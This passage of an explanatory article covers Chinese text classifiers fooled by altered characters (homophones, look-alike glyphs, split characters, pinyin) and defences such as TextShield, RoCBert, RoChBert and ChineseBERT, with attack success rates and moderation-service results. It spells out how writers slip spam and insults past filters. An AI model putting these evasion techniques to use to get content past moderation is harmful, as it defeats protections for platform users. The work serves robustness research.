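# Training language models to withstand altered characters in Chinese and other non-Latin scripts

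## How characters get altered and why language models fail on them

A language model is robust to altered characters if it handles a text correctly after some of the characters have changed, provided that a human reader can still recover the meaning. Most early studies dealt with English, but in Chinese a writer can replace a character with another that sounds the same or looks nearly the same. People do this by accident when they type, and on purpose to get an advertisement or an insult past an automatic filter. Readers can usually still understand the text, but language models, the neural networks that classify, translate and generate text, often fail. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020) cut the accuracy of a news classifier from 91.8% to 0% by changing fewer than two characters per text on average, and found that the changes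 barely affected human readers. Their attack relied on access to the model's internal workings, which a spammer would not normally have, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to everyday conditions.

### Shape, sound and meaning

A Chinese character has a visible shape (its glyph), a one-syllable pronunciation, and a meaning. Most characters are made of smaller components that hint at the meaning and the sound. The symbol tests in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) rely on this property.

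Chinese has far fewer syllables than characters. Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin pronunciation in Latin letters, has only about 400 different syllables, ignoring tone, according to an estimate in *RoCBert* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022), which presents a Chinese language model of that name. The first level of the Table of General Standard Chinese Characters, from which *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) draws replacement characters for its tests, has 3,500 common characters. On average, almost nine of these share a spelling, and some syllables, such as *shi*, have many more.

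Most people who type Chinese use a pinyin keyboard. They enter the letters of a word, normally without the tone, and choose from a list of candidate words. They can get the letters wrong or pick the wrong candidate, as Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *READIN*, a benchmark of real input errors. These unintended errors are called natural noise, and most of them preserve the sound. *Spelling Error Correction with Soft-Masked BERT* (2020) estimates that about 80% of Chinese spelling errors are homophones. For *CSCD-NS*, Hu, Meng and Zhou (2022) labelled 40,000 sentences from the social media platform Weibo and found that over 97% of the wrong characters had pinyin that matched the intended character's or differed from it by one letter.

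In the same data, 49.4% of typing errors produced another valid Chinese word, compared with an average of 23.3% in three older collections of learners' essays. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the input software, which uses its own language model to suggest words that suit the context. A typist can easily get 不在 ("not at") instead of 不再 ("no longer"), both *bu zai*, but the software would hardly ever offer the non-word 错勿 for 错误 ("mistake"), although the two sound alike. Swapping in random homophones therefore imitates real typing poorly, and human judges in the READIN project also found real typing errors more plausible than random ones. Hu and colleagues used an error-detection model to pick out suspicious sentences before people labelled them, so their proportions may understate the kinds of error that such a model misses.

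Shape errors have other causes. *Chinese Spelling Error Detection Using a Fusion Lattice LSTM* (2019) attributes errors such as 太 for 大 to optical character recognition, the software that turns images of text into characters. Handwriting mistakes can also create characters that do not exist. According to the survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), these are rare in digital text because typing systems offer only a fixed set of characters.

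Deliberate alterations differ from accidental ones because the writer wants readers to understand a word that a filter will miss. *RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 菠菜 ("spinach") for 博彩 ("gambling"), both *bo cai*, and of 薇 for 微, which sound the same and share most of their strokes. The writer can also choose an unlikely substitute or mix several methods in one word, which a pinyin keyboard seldom does.

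### One sentence, four alterations

A perturbation is any change to a text's characters that still lets a human reader recover its meaning. The table shows four kinds of perturbation on one sentence about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Su and colleagues use this sentence as the running example in a longer list.

| Kind of change | Text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 科比的精神值得永远学习 | "Kobe's spirit is worth studying forever" |
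| Homophone substitution | 克比的精神值得永远学习 | 克 (*kè*) replaces 科 (*kē*); only the tone differs |
| Glyph-similar substitution | 科此的精神值得永远学习 | 此 (*cǐ*) replaces 比 (*bǐ*); the shapes are close, the sounds are not |
| Character splitting | 禾斗匕匕的精神值得永远学习 | 禾 and 斗 are the two halves of 科; 匕匕 resembles 比 |
| Replacement by pinyin | kebi的精神值得永远学习 | Latin letters spell out the name |

Writers can stack these changes, for instance by turning *kebi* into *keb1*. Chinese readers recover the name in each case, partly from practice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Argot* that people who type in pinyin see wrong homophones all the time, and that many components are themselves characters, so a split character stays legible. Deletion, a common trick in English, works badly in Chinese. "Folish" is still recognizable as "foolish", but 不好 ("bad") becomes 好 ("good") when its first character is deleted.

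### How a BERT-type model represents a character

Much of the work on this problem started from BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). A tokenizer first splits the text into the units the model reads, and in most Chinese versions each character is one unit. The tokenizer looks up each unit's number in a fixed vocabulary, and that number selects one row of a large table. The row is the character's embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the base version that *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024) describes. To this embedding the model adds one list of numbers for the character's position and another for the sentence it belongs to. Twelve layers of computation then mix information between all the characters, so the output for each one depends on its neighbours.

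The values in the table come from pretraining, which is general training on large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT is pretrained mainly through masked-word prediction, in which the training program hides 15% of the units and the model predicts the vocabulary number of each hidden unit from the text on both sides. A developer then fine-tunes the model by adding an output layer for a specific task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, and continuing training on a smaller set of labelled examples.

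This procedure uses neither strokes nor pronunciation. The characters 微 and 薇 have different vocabulary numbers and therefore different rows, and training brings two rows closer only if the characters occur in similar contexts, which these two do not. 微 means "tiny" and begins 微信, the name of the messaging service WeChat, while 薇 occurs mainly in plant names and women's names. A reader notices at once that 薇 is 微 with the grass component on top, but BERT receives only two unrelated numbers, so an advertiser who writes 薇信 replaces a strong clue with a misleading one. The model can still learn the connection if its pretraining text contains the misspelling often enough.

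BERT's pretraining includes some wrong characters. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), pretraining replaces one in ten of the units selected for prediction with a random unit instead of hiding it, which affects 1.5% of all units. But a random character from the whole vocabulary seldom resembles the one it replaces, so this noise trains the model to allow for an occasional wrong character and gives it no hint about which character the writer meant.

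The four versions of the Kobe sentence disrupt this process in different ways. Writing 克比 or 科此 makes one row out of eleven wrong and leaves the rest in place. Splitting replaces two characters with four, each with an unrelated meaning ("grain", "dipper", "dagger" twice), and shifts the rest of the sentence two positions along. The tokenizer encodes pinyin as Latin-letter tokens, and the model has learned little about Chinese names in that form.

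### The attacks that serve as tests

To measure robustness, researchers run programs that search for alterations that make a model fail. PWWS, TextBugger, TextFooler (from *Is BERT Really Robust?*, 2019) and Argot recur in the Chinese literature. All four treat the model as a black box, using only its predicted labels and confidence scores to find the words that most affect its prediction. They then replace those words one at a time with substitutes that a human reader should accept, and stop once the predicted label changes.

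Argot, the only one of the four designed for Chinese, segments a sentence into words, deletes each in turn and records how far the model's confidence falls. Starting with the word whose deletion lowers confidence most, it produces five variants: a synonym, a shuffled order of characters, a split character, a glyph-similar character and a word of similar sound. Words of similar sound include exact homophones and common regional confusions, such as *an* for *ang* or *z* for *zh*. To find a glyph-similar character, the program adds, removes or exchanges a component, checks that the result is a real character, and uses a small image-comparison network to pick the candidate that looks closest to the original. It sends every variant to the model and continues until one succeeds. Against four classifiers of shopping and hotel reviews, all of an older type than BERT, Zhang and colleagues reported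 success on 93.7% to 99.7% of texts while changing 9% to 14% of the characters.

An attack's name does not always indicate what it changes. PWWS replaces English words with synonyms. Zhang, Li and colleagues adapted it and TextBugger to Chinese for the RoChBert experiments, but kept only the method of finding important words and replaced characters with others of similar shape or sound. Su and colleagues rebuilt TextFooler with Chinese components and left it a synonym attack. A model that withstands "TextFooler" in one paper may therefore not have been tested on homophones.

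### Measures

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered text. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that an attack can make the model misclassify, and the modification rate is the share of characters that the attack changes. An attack that can change every character can fool almost any model, so many researchers cap the modification rate, often at 20%. The Kobe sentence has eleven characters, so this cap allows two changes (18%) but not three (27%).

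Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly, which makes its clean accuracy 90%. An attack without a cap finds a damaging alteration for 72 of those 90 texts. Its success rate is 72/90, or 80%, and the model still labels 18 of the 100 texts correctly. If only 36 of the 72 alterations stayed within 20% of the characters, the capped success rate is 36/90, or 40%, and 54 texts survive. Some papers report the surviving share, accuracy under attack, and the two measures convert into each other:

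accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The cap can greatly change an attack's success rate. In the RoChBert experiments, PWWS fooled an ordinary BERT classifier of Chinese reviews on 83.6% of texts without a cap and 67.7% with one. An attack that picked its targets at random fooled the same classifier on 52.8% of texts without a cap but only 8.2% with one. The random attack needed to change 43% of the characters on average, while PWWS needed to change only 13%. Most of the damage in a capped test therefore comes from changing the few words that most affect the classifier's decision, and a defence that works well against random replacement may do little against a targeted attack.

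The average modification rate can mislead because it covers only successful attacks. It normally rises when a defence works, since the attacker has to change more, but it can fall if the only attacks that still succeed are on a few easy texts. With character splitting, the rate also depends on how changes are counted. The altered name 禾斗匕匕 changes two of the eleven original characters, a rate of 18%. For natural noise, researchers often count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, then divide by the length of the original. Counted that way, the same alteration takes four steps, a rate of 36%, which would exceed a 20% cap.

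### Success against readability

A high success rate means little if the altered text no longer has the same meaning. Liu, Cai and Qi (2023), in *Expanding Scope*, tested this trade-off when they adapted English attack methods to Chinese. They attacked a BERT classifier of shopping reviews and a news classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They call the news task "entailment" (judging whether one statement follows from another), but its labels are topics such as sports and finance. They attacked 500 texts per method, using the same search procedure each time and varying only the source of the substitutes: synonyms from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into units of meaning; words predicted by a masked-word model; homophones; or characters that share a component. A combined attack used all four sources. They rejected any altered text whose similarity to the original, as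 computed by a separate sentence-encoding model, fell below 0.9. Four volunteers then scored 30 successful examples per method from 1 to 5, for fluency and for how well the original label still fitted.

| Substitute (shopping reviews, with filter) | Attack success | Text changed | Label still fits | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet synonyms | 56.5% | 28.0% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| Words predicted by a model | 48.0% | 28.7% | 3.41 | 3.70 |
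| Homophones | 49.6% | 38.2% | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Characters with a shared component | 31.0% | 36.6% | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| All four combined | 87.5% | 31.7% | 3.13 | 2.94 |

Synonyms had the highest success rate of any single method but produced the worst text. Liu and colleagues found that the classifier handled common synonyms well, so the attack succeeded mainly with distant ones. One example replaced "terrible" with a word for "mediocre", and a model that changes its verdict after such an edit is arguably correct. Homophones succeeded almost as often, and the volunteers mostly agreed that the label still held, which makes homophones better evidence of a real failure. On the news texts, homophones were the most successful single method, at 86.2%, and again scored highest for preserving the label (4.43), although model-predicted words read more fluently (3.90 against 3.57).

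Glyph-similar characters did the least harm on both tasks, which may be partly due to how Liu and colleagues chose them. They accepted any character that shared a component with the original, and such pairs are often easy to tell apart. Choosing more strictly, by overall likeness, might have made the altered text more readable. The low success rate is also weak evidence of what a careful human writer could achieve.

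The similarity filter further complicates the comparison. Without it, the success rate of homophone substitutions on the reviews rises from 49.6% to 74.1%, but the volunteers scored only texts that had passed the filter. The filter's encoder is itself a language model, so altered characters may disrupt it as they do the classifier, and it could reject texts that people read easily.

Individual failures often depend on one character. In one review, 不好 ("not good") became 部好, with 不 replaced by its homophone 部 ("department"), and 刺鼻 ("pungent") became 词鼻. The changes left 好 ("good") intact but removed the 不 that negated it, and the classifier's prediction went from 99% negative to 89% positive.

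### Where a defence can act

To prevent such failures, a developer can change the input features, the training text or the tokenizer. The input features can include numbers that represent each character's shape and pronunciation, so that similar-sounding characters such as 克 and 科 share some features before the model trains on any errors. 此 and 比 look alike but sound different, so the model needs the shape features to connect them. The tokenizer can split text into smaller units, such as pinyin letters or strokes, so that similar characters share some of their units.

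Changing the training text means including altered sentences in pretraining or fine-tuning. The most common form is adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model and then trains it further on the successful examples with their correct labels. Liu and colleagues did this with 1,000 shopping reviews. The success rate of filtered homophone attacks fell from 49.6% to 35.9%, and that of the combined attack from 87.5% to 60.3%. Their reported reduction of "up to 49.32%" is a relative figure for glyph-similar substitution, where the rate fell from 31.0% to 15.7%, about 15 percentage points. They gave no clean accuracy for the retrained model, so it is unknown whether the training made it less accurate on unaltered text. They also tested the model on the same kinds of change they had trained it on. It is harder to establish how well such training works against an unseen perturbation,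 a kind of change that was absent from the training.

The alternative is to restore the text first and leave the model unchanged. Researchers have built training sets for this that cover full pinyin, abbreviated pinyin, split characters and mixtures of them, as in *Learning from Mistakes* (2024). Recovering the original characters is difficult even with ordinary typing errors. On the Weibo sentences, a BERT model that Hu and colleagues trained to correct errors reached a sentence-level F1 score of 64.1 out of 100. F1 combines the share of corrections that are right with the share of errors that the model repairs. Training the model on two million simulated typing errors beforehand raised the score to 73.0.

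Deliberate attacks are even harder to defend against because the attacker can search for alterations that defeat both the restorer and the classifier. Zhang, Li and colleagues placed an open-source spelling corrector in front of their BERT review classifier and let the attacks query the pair as one system. With the corrector, TextBugger's uncapped success rate fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, but its capped rate rose from 69.3% to 71.3%. Clean accuracy dropped from 95.3% to 94.4% because the corrector introduced mistakes of its own. They tried only this one general-purpose corrector, so their results don't show how well a restorer trained on deliberate alterations could work.

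## TextShield: restoring altered text, then reading it by meaning, shape and sound

The corrector that failed to protect BERT in the RoChBert experiments was a general tool for ordinary spelling errors. Two years earlier, *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) had combined a restorer for deliberate alterations with a classifier that uses each character's shape and sound as well as its meaning. The team, from Zhejiang University, Alibaba, Fudan University and Pennsylvania State University, wanted to detect abusive and pornographic posts on Chinese social media. A 2023 defence for English text, also called *TextShield*, is unrelated.

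One example in the TextShield paper is a comment that calls an author an idiot and the author's novel rubbish. The altered version has 智樟 for 智障 ("idiot"), 垃极 for 垃圾 ("rubbish") and a stray *t* inside another word. An unprotected classifier rated the original 98.3% toxic and the altered version 71.3% normal. TextShield's restorer repaired 智障 and deleted the *t*, but left 垃极 unchanged. This partial repair brought the toxic rating to 74.2%, and adding the shape and sound features raised it to 98.2%.

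### Restoration as translation

Li and colleagues treated restoration as machine translation, with altered Chinese as the source language and ordinary Chinese as the target. An encoder reads the altered sentence, and a decoder writes the restored one a character at a time. Both are two-layer LSTMs, networks that process text in order and keep a running summary of it. An attention mechanism gives the decoder a weighted summary of the input for each character it writes, and a residual layer helps it copy the many characters that need no repair.

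The probability of a restored sentence x* given an altered sentence x is the product of the probabilities of its characters:

p(x* | x) = ∏ₜ p(x*ₜ | x*₁, …, x*ₜ₋₁, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the attention summary for position t. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the average negative log probability of the original sentence over a set D of altered and original pairs:

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(x_original | x_altered; θ)

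When restoring text, the decoder keeps several promising partial sentences at each step and returns the most probable complete one it finds. Because it writes a new sentence, the output can be shorter than the input. This lets the model rejoin a split character, delete an inserted symbol or turn pinyin back into characters, which a corrector that replaces characters one for one cannot do.

For each of the two detection tasks, the team generated two million training pairs, half from film comments on the review site Douban and half from its own toxic-content collections. It altered the texts in six ways, modelled on what users of Chinese platforms do:

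| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Inserting a meaningless symbol | 没有 ("not have") → 没t有 |
| Replacement by pinyin, sometimes misspelled | 智障 → *zhi zhang* or *zhi zhnag* |
| Character splitting | 炸弹 ("bomb") → 火乍弓单 |
| Using the traditional form of a simplified character | 裸体 ("naked") → 裸體 |
| Glyph-similar substitution | 赌博 ("gambling") → 堵搏 |
| Homophone substitution | 色情 ("pornography") → 涩情 |

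Over 98% of the altered posts that Li and colleagues collected from real users fell into one of these categories. Insertions and pinyin were the most common. The team also built the same six alterations into TextBugger, the attack it later used for testing, so the restorer's training had covered every kind of change in the attack.

### Three embeddings for each character

The restored text goes to a classifier that represents each character by three lists of 128 numbers. The first is a semantic embedding trained by the skip-gram method, in which a program learns a character's numbers by predicting the characters around it. TextShield uses characters instead of words because an altered word is usually missing from a word vocabulary.

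For the glyph embedding, TextShield draws each character as a 24-by-24-pixel image. A small convolutional network, which slides pattern detectors across the image, turns it into numbers and is trained together with the classifier. For the phonetic embedding, the team converted each text to pinyin and applied the skip-gram method to the syllables.

The characters 赌 and 堵 look alike and are both pronounced *dǔ*, so the shape and sound embeddings can both link them, whereas 色 and 涩 share only the sound *sè*.

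Li and colleagues tried two ways of combining the embeddings. In early fusion, the three lists are simply joined into one of 384 numbers before the classifier processes them. With S, G and P for the semantic, glyph and phonetic embeddings and ⊕ for joining, the input is

V = S ⊕ G ⊕ P

In intermediate fusion, each embedding first passes through a network of its own, and the classifier joins the outputs of the three networks:

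V = F_S(S) ⊕ F_G(G) ⊕ F_P(P)

Intermediate fusion can separately learn patterns in the sequence of sounds or shapes, but it needs more parameters. A final layer converts V into the probabilities of "toxic" and "normal".

According to its abstract, TextShield works with any Chinese classifier without retraining. This is true of the restorer, which processes text before it reaches the classifier. But the added embeddings change the classifier's input, so they require new training, and the team trained all its classifiers from scratch.

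### Data and classifiers

The team collected 40,000 public comments for each task from sites such as Weibo and the shopping platform Taobao. Alibaba's moderation service, GreenNet, labeled the comments, and native speakers then checked the labels. After discarding texts with inconsistent labels or altered words, the team kept 10,000 toxic and 10,000 normal texts per task, with an average length of about 40 characters. It also gathered 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic texts that users had altered.

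The two classifiers were TextCNN, which looks for informative sequences of two to four characters, and BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions. Both are smaller and older in design than BERT. The baselines were these classifiers without protection, and the same classifiers with text first corrected by either Pycorrector, the open-source project that the RoChBert team also used, or TextCorrector, a commercial service from the search company Baidu.

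### How much each part helped

The table shows TextCNN's results on abuse detection, with intermediate fusion wherever the embeddings are used. The user-altered texts are those with up to three altered words. For the transferred attacks, the team generated 1,000 altered texts that fooled the unprotected classifier, then tested the protected ones on them. In the adaptive attacks, TextBugger could query the whole pipeline, including the restorer, and change up to four words per text.

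| Defence | Clean accuracy | User-altered texts caught | Transferred attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48.0% | – | 86.0% |
| Pycorrector | 84% | 50.6% | 74.9% | 83.0% |
| TextCorrector | 85% | 48.5% | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Added embeddings only | 87% | 73.2% | 37.1% | 62.2% |
| Restorer only | 87% | 86.9% | 21.9% | 37.5% |
| Restorer and embeddings | 88% | 92.0% | 8.8% | 21.9% |

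The restorer accounted for most of the gain here, but with BiLSTM on pornography detection the two parts were about equally useful. In that case, the adaptive attack succeeded on 84.6% of texts without a defence, 54.8% with the restorer and 55.0% with the embeddings. Combining the two parts, with the better fusion method in each case, lowered the rate to between 21.9% and 24.7% in all four pairings of classifier and task. The 74.5% reduction that the team reports for abuse detection is the relative fall from 86.0% to 21.9%, or 64 percentage points.

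On clean text, the full system's accuracy stayed within one point of the unprotected classifier's with intermediate fusion, but fell by two points in every pairing with early fusion. The general correctors lowered accuracy by up to four points because they mistook some toxic words for misspellings and changed them.

Pycorrector and TextCorrector also restored altered text badly. Li and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is the number of edits needed to reach the correct text, divided by that text's length. In the abusive texts that users had altered, the rate was 0.292 before any repair. Pycorrector raised it to 0.319, TextCorrector left it almost unchanged at 0.291, and TextShield's restorer lowered it to 0.122. On the pornographic texts, TextShield's restorer lowered it from 0.337 to 0.197.

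Homophones were the hardest change to undo. The restorer corrected more than 60% of the insertions in the abusive and pornographic texts, but fewer than 20% of the homophone substitutions in the abusive texts and fewer than 30% in the pornographic ones. Homophones are harder to spot than stray symbols because they are ordinary characters, and each could stand for many others. Li and colleagues argue that the repair need not be complete, since the classifier can often reach the right label once one or two words are readable again, and the high detection rates support this.

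All the user-altered texts were toxic, though, so accuracy on them measures only the share of toxic posts caught, and a system that labelled everything toxic would score 100%. The clean test would reveal this fault on correctly written text, but the team did not test harmless posts with typing errors. A restorer trained partly on toxic sentences might turn those into insults.

TextBugger still succeeded against the full system with some alterations, especially misspelled pinyin, such as a dot inside a syllable or a substituted letter. The classifiers read one character at a time, so writing a word as *zhi zhang* replaces two Chinese characters with eight letters and a space, which can be misspelled in many ways. Successful attacks on the full system changed slightly fewer words on average than those on the unprotected classifier (1.93 against 2.19). Li and colleagues attributed this to text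 length, because the successful attacks were mostly on longer texts, which their models handled less well. They judged the altered texts by automatic similarity measures and ran no user study, so it is unclear how many of the texts people would still have understood.

### Commercial moderation services

Li and colleagues also ran TextBugger against four commercial services whose providers claimed they could handle altered characters. On abusive texts, the attack succeeded in 86.8% of cases against GreenNet, 88.8% against Huawei Moderation, 90.3% against Netease Yidun and 93.8% against Baidu TextCensoring, compared with 21.9% against TextShield with TextCNN. On pornographic texts, it succeeded in 81.4% to 89.7% of cases against the services and 23.6% against TextShield.

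TextShield had large advantages in this comparison. Its classifiers were trained on texts from the same collections as the test texts, and its restorer on the same alterations that the attack used, while the services had to apply their own definitions of abuse to unfamiliar data. The services' accuracy at detecting abuse in unaltered text was 70.4% to 80.5%, compared with 88% for TextShield. The test is better evidence that the services were easy to fool than that TextShield would have done a better job in their place.

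Commercial text services were still easy to fool several years later. In *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems*, Huang and Chen (2024) attacked Baidu's service with offensive posts and cut its accuracy from 96.4% to 25.2%. The accuracy of an Alibaba service fell from 89.8% to 36.6%.

In 2020, the TextShield team wrote that it was integrating the system into GreenNet, but it gave no results from live use. The team expected the extra parameters to make moderation somewhat slower or more expensive. It had not tested the system against attackers with access to the model's internal workings.

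### Restoration against robust training

Restoration had already done well in English. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton attacked a BERT sentiment classifier by swapping two letters in one word of a sentence, which cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 64.1%. Adversarial training raised accuracy only to 69.2%, but placing a word-recognition model in front of the classifier raised it to 88.3%. For dropped letters, accuracy was 63.6% with adversarial training and 81.1% with restoration, and for added letters it was 50.0% and 78.0%. The restorer can locate a misspelled English word because it is usually not a real word, whereas a Chinese homophone substitution leaves a valid character in place of the original.

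Later Chinese studies argued against restoration, at least when it relied on general correctors. TextShield's first author and colleagues compared a spelling corrector with AdvGraph, a classifier that uses a graph of confusable characters, in *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2021). On advertisements that spammers had altered by hand, the corrector raised TextCNN's accuracy from 63.0% to 75.8%, and AdvGraph raised it to 91.6%. The corrector hardly helped against an adaptive attack. It lowered TextBugger's success rate against a BiLSTM classifier from 75.7% to 73.8% on one task and from 75.9% to 71.6% on the other, while AdvGraph lowered it to about 40% on both. By then the team regarded both correction and adversarial training as static defences that work mainly against known variants.

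Su and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own model, RoCBert, which was pretrained on altered sentences. For each of five tasks, they took the rival model with the best clean accuracy and put a trained spelling corrector in front of it. The corrector improved accuracy under attack only slightly, and on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it lowered accuracy under one of the three attacks. Adversarial training helped the rival models much more, but they were trained on output from the same attack program used to test them. RoCBert, which had not seen that program's output in training, did about as well and sometimes better.

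Su and colleagues see a basic flaw in restoration. A corrector has to recover the exact original, which is harder than classifying the text, and it passes any mistakes to a model that cannot undo them. Correction also takes extra time for every text. TextShield's classifier is designed to tolerate incomplete repairs by using the shape and sound of characters as well as their meaning, and its results suggest that this can work. A classifier that uses only meaning lacks this tolerance.

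Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison, testing the corrector and classifier as one system on the reviews and three other datasets. The table shows TextBugger's success rate against BERT under the 20% cap, with clean accuracy in brackets. RoChBert here means BERT fine-tuned on altered texts with features from a graph of confusable characters.

| Dataset | BERT | BERT with Pycorrector | RoChBert |
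|---|---|---|---|
| Product and hotel reviews | 69.3% (95.3%) | 71.3% (94.4%) | 34.9% (95.8%) |
| Film comments | 60.2% (93.0%) | 63.2% (92.9%) | 29.2% (92.8%) |
| News topics | 43.2% (98.1%) | 46.0% (98.1%) | 9.1% (98.0%) |
| Sentence inference | 36.0% (71.6%) | 36.1% (70.6%) | 24.2% (67.3%) |

The corrector made the capped attack more successful on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three other BERT-type models. Across all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the corrector lowered the capped attack's success rate in only one. It lowered the uncapped attack's success rate in 12, by at most 7.4 points. The results probably differ because a small change can succeed by making the corrector damage an important word.

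Robust fine-tuning did much better, but it used TextBugger examples for training. It also lowered clean accuracy on sentence inference by more than four points, compared with one point for the corrector.

The RoCBert, RoChBert and AdvGraph papers tested correctors built for spelling mistakes. Pycorrector also failed in the TextShield experiments, where the purpose-built restorer succeeded. None of the three later papers tested that restorer, so their results are evidence against putting a general corrector in front of a classifier, but they leave TextShield's own method largely untested.

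### Restorers for disguised words

More recently, researchers have returned to building restorers for deliberate changes. Huang and Chen's attack follows chains of association, such as from 幼稚 ("naive") to the English word *naive* and then to 拿衣服 ("take clothes"), which sounds roughly like it. Their defence finds words that are in the attack's map of associations but not in the classifier's vocabulary, then follows the map back to a word in that vocabulary. This raised the accuracy of six classifiers and services on altered offensive texts by 38 to 57 percentage points, and changed their accuracy on unaltered texts by at most 1.3 points. These figures are a best case, because the defender had the attacker's map.

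They tried adversarial training on the same data. Replacing 10% of the offensive training texts with altered versions improved every model they retrained, and replacing more improved them further. Accuracy on unaltered text also rose, which surprised them because making a model more robust often lowers it. They did not test either defence against an attacker who knew about it.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, focused on the homophones that TextShield's restorer had failed to restore. They argue that ordinary spelling correctors are a poor fit because they are trained mostly on standard Chinese with accidental errors, whereas insults are unusual text with deliberate ones. Their method, C²TU, needs no training. It uses a list of toxic words and a graph that links characters with the same pinyin, ignoring tone, or with sounds that speakers of some dialects confuse, such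 as *n* and *l*. It then searches a sentence for any string that could be a disguised form of a listed word, such as 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken") for 垃圾 ("rubbish").

This search produces many false alarms. It matches the innocent word 干净 ("clean"), for example, to 杠精 ("troll"). C²TU therefore uses a language model to check each candidate in context. In the version for large language models, it computes the probability of the whole sentence X as written and of the version X′ with the toxic word put in, and considers a replacement only if

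log P(X′) > log P(X)

The method makes the replacement with the largest gain first, recalculates the gains of the others and stops when no replacement makes the sentence more probable. Because it compares whole sentences, it can use the words before and after the suspicious string. A second version uses BERT's masked-word prediction on each character of the candidate.

Ma and colleagues tested C²TU on two collections of toxic Chinese posts. They compared it with two spelling correctors and with large language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, prompted to restore the text. They report an F1 score up to 71% higher than the best competitor's and accuracy up to 35% higher. They describe C²TU as the first method for this task in Chinese, although TextShield's restorer covered six kinds of alteration, including homophones, five years earlier. They did not include TextShield in the comparison.

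C²TU can restore only words on its list, and only when the altered word still sounds like the original. A split character or a newly coined insult passes through unchanged. The main tests measured how accurately the method restored characters, so it is unclear how much it would help a moderation classifier or how well it would work against a writer who changes tactics.

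## ChineseBERT: adding shape and pronunciation without training on noise

TextShield added shape and sound to small classifiers. A year later, *ChineseBERT* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) built the same information into a full BERT-type model before pretraining. The paper aimed for higher accuracy on ordinary text and included no tests on altered characters. Results from later attacks by other teams help show whether the features alone make a model robust. The shape features grew out of *Glyce* (Meng, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which computed a vector for each character from images of it in modern and historical scripts.

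Sun and colleagues included character shape because it carries some meaning. For example, 液 ("liquid"), 河 ("river") and 湖 ("lake") share a component that means water. The model also uses pronunciation because it can separate two meanings of one character, such as 乐, which means "music" when read *yuè* and "happy" when read *lè*. About 700 of the 7,000 common characters have more than one pronunciation.

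### From images and letters to one embedding

ChineseBERT builds its glyph embedding from 24-by-24-pixel images of each character in three fonts, FangSong, XingKai and LiShu. The model joins all the pixel values into one list and passes them through a single fully connected layer, which computes each output number as a weighted sum of every pixel. Three images of this size contain 1,728 values, but the paper gives 2,352, which is the number for 28-by-28-pixel images.

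The convolutional networks in Glyce and TextShield apply the same filters at every position, but ChineseBERT's layer has a separate weight for each pixel, so moving or shrinking a component changes which weights apply to it. The character 微 fills the whole square on its own, but in 薇 it is squeezed under the grass component. The two glyph embeddings may therefore be less similar than a reader would expect.

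ChineseBERT builds its pinyin embedding with pypinyin, an open-source program that works out a character's pronunciation from context and writes it as letters followed by a tone symbol. 科 (*kē*) becomes *k*, *e*, 1, padded with filler symbols to a length of eight. A small convolutional network then examines each pair of neighbouring symbols and keeps only each pattern detector's strongest response. 科 and 克 (*kè*) share the pair *k*–*e* but differ in the pairs that include the tone. Exact homophones such as 在 and 再 get identical pinyin embeddings.

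Because pypinyin uses context to choose pronunciations, substituting one character could also change the pinyin of an unaltered character next to it. If a writer replaces 音乐 ("music") with 因乐, the program may no longer recognize the word and may read 乐 as *lè* instead of *yuè*.

The model then joins the character embedding c, the glyph embedding g and the pinyin embedding p. In the base version, each has 768 numbers. A second fully connected layer, with the weight matrix W, reduces the 2,304 numbers to 768:

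e = W(c ⊕ g ⊕ p) = W_c c + W_g g + W_p p

The second form splits W into three blocks, one for each embedding, and leaves out a constant. The model adds the position embedding to e, and the rest of the network is an ordinary BERT. The blocks stay the same after training, so the model mixes the embeddings the same way in every sentence, whereas RoCBert adjusts the mixture to the context.

ChineseBERT's shape and pronunciation features can connect a character to a substitute that looks or sounds like it. They help little with character splitting, because the model computes them separately for each written character. When 科 is split into 禾 (*hé*) and 斗 (*dǒu*), neither half has the sound of 科 or its full shape.

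### Pretraining and accuracy on clean text

Sun and colleagues pretrained ChineseBERT from scratch on about four billion characters of web text. They used BERT's masked-word prediction task but hid whole words 90% of the time, because a single missing character is often too easy to guess. The task never requires the model to predict a character's shape or pronunciation.

ChineseBERT was modestly more accurate than BERT. On a difficult set of news headlines, it scored 58.95%, compared with 56.58% for BERT and 58.33% for ERNIE, which was pretrained on more varied text. On product and hotel reviews, where BERT already scored 95.4%, ChineseBERT scored 95.7%.

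To isolate the features, Sun and colleagues pretrained versions of the model without one or both of them, using the same data and number of steps. On finding the names of people, places and organizations in text, the F1 score was 81.65 with both features, 80.48 without pinyin, 80.13 without glyphs and 79.76 with neither. This is the cleanest evidence that the features help, but it comes from one dataset of unaltered text, and the team did not attack the four versions. Later attack studies compared ChineseBERT with models that also differ in training text and masking, which makes their results harder to interpret.

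### ChineseBERT under attack

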